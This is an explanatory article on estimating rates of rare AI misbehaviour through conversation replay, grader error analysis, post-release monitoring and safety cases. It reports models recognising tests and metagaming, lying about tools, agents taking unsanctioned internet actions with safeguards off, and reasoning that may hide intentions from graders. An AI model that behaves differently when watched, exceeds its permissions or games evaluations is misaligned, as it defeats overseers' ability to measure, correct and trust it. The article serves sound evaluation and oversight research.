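Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, than for other behaviours. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and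 contains little agent work.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their last command returned. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a matching copy of the code and past tool responses. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. When the model imitating the tools lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

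OpenAI later ran such a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of an improvement on those tasks, but Astra's rate is still unknown because OpenAI did not state Sol's.

Replay is still limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

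### Models that recognise a test

A conventional program does not behave differently because someone is testing it, unless its developers wrote it to. Language models, however, can recognise tests from the way people write them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that signs of test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

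Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a conversation was a test, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned being tested, and looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others would check or grade its work.

| Type of conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
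| Replayed use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises tests as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, a scheming test would show a rate of 0.0001%, about 9,500 times lower than in real use. Replay would show almost exactly the true rate. This is an extreme case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. If it recognised only the 26.8% of scheming tests that it identified as tests in its reasoning, the test would show 0.73%, about a quarter too low.

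Nobody knows where a given model lies between those two cases, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, doubted how much its own tests could show.

### Graders, new uses and attackers

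A grader is a test oracle, and for rare behaviour even a small share of false alarms can swamp the real cases. If r is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the grader catches and f its false alarm rate, the measured rate is

rs + (1 − r)f.

If the true rate of bad behaviour is 0.01%, a grader that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones gives a measured rate of roughly 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate.

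Comparing forecasts with real use does not reveal a grader's errors when the same grader produces both figures. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but the close match between their forecasts and results is evidence about the replay, not the graders. They also warn that graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reveal less of their intentions there.

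Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the OpenAI judge used in the comparison with Petri might favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the comparison with a different judge, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, though the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

The way people use models also changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. People also give more capable models new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. In limited internal use, it showed unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests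 from the incidents and improved the model and its safeguards before restoring limited access. Replaying short chats could not have measured how often a model misbehaves on tasks that last for days.

Attackers choose their inputs, so a rate from ordinary conversations does not apply to them.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, an observed rate of 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0%, the rate at which 10 or more such runs would have a 2.5% chance, to 14.6%, the rate at which 10 or fewer would have the same chance.

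The interval assumes that the runs were independent. If many of them were repeated attempts at a few tasks, it should be wider.

Even a precise figure would not apply to normal use, because the agents ran with safeguards switched off. The rate on the same tasks would be about 0.08% if the safeguards stopped 99% of these actions and about 4% if they stopped half, and the 122 runs provide no evidence about which is closer to the truth. Ordinary users also give agents different tasks, on which the rate could be much lower even without safeguards.

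The result still shows that the behaviour is common enough under those conditions for developers to study and correct. An assessor could also use the upper limit of 14.6% as a cautious estimate of how often the behaviour would occur on similar tasks if all the safeguards failed.

### Monitoring real use

After release, developers can count failures in actual use instead of predicting them. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were red-teaming the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest level, which covers failures such as coherent scheming.

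If we count only 10 million sessions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of the most serious failures, provided the monitor catches all of them. If it catches only a tenth, the bound rises to 3 in a million. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so a failure that is hard for both people and the monitor to see would not appear in either count.

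The bound also covers only use by OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from customers' work. If the model was updated during the five months, the bound is an average over several versions.

### What current safety cases rest on

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context of deployment. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have only recently begun to write safety cases. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that most such work considers a model's capabilities without reference to any particular deployment. A pfd depends on an operational profile, which requires a particular deployment.

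Their proposal, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded, combines arguments about ethics, the whole system and the model. For a model with one purpose, the argument mainly justifies the training and test data and the safety requirements. For a general-purpose model, the evidence comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming. Red-teaming cannot measure the rate of bad behaviour, and evaluations can do so only if their inputs represent actual use. The whole-system argument could help in choosing such inputs, because it describes where and how people will use the model.

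OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, confine models to isolated computing environments and attack those environments to find gaps. They should also keep records that nobody can alter and monitor models live. Most of these measures prevent, remove or contain faults, and only the monitoring and the records could show how often models misbehave. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

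By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. At each stage, reviewers judge whether several layers of protection are enough together. The layers may not fail independently, because a model capable enough to get round one may also get round another.

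Some safety cases avoid rates by arguing that a model cannot do a particular kind of harm. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include these "inability" arguments in their review, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. If the claim is true, the rate of that harm is zero whatever anyone asks, including attackers. The claim therefore resembles a claim that a program is free of faults, and red-teaming is the right kind of evidence for it. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that a red team would find the ability 90% of the time if it were there. If the red team finds nothing, the probability that the model lacks the ability rises from 50% to 91%. The 90% figure needs its own evidence, for instance from trials on models known to have the ability. The argument no longer works once a model acquires the ability.

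Lee and colleagues also list operational data as a type of evidence that a safety case can use. They note that developers often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Supporting this claim requires failure rates for both. They add that companies building on another firm's model may not control when it changes, so a measured rate may apply to a version that is no longer running.

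A safety case for a coding agent might claim that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 includes a serious unauthorised action. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes 300,000 representative runs in which the grader finds no such action, or 375,000 if it misses a random fifth of these actions. A simulation several times the size of OpenAI's 54,000 tasks could cover that many runs before release, and according to the monitoring records, a large company's staff can produce them in days. Neither source would provide nearly enough runs to support a claim of less than one failure in a billion.
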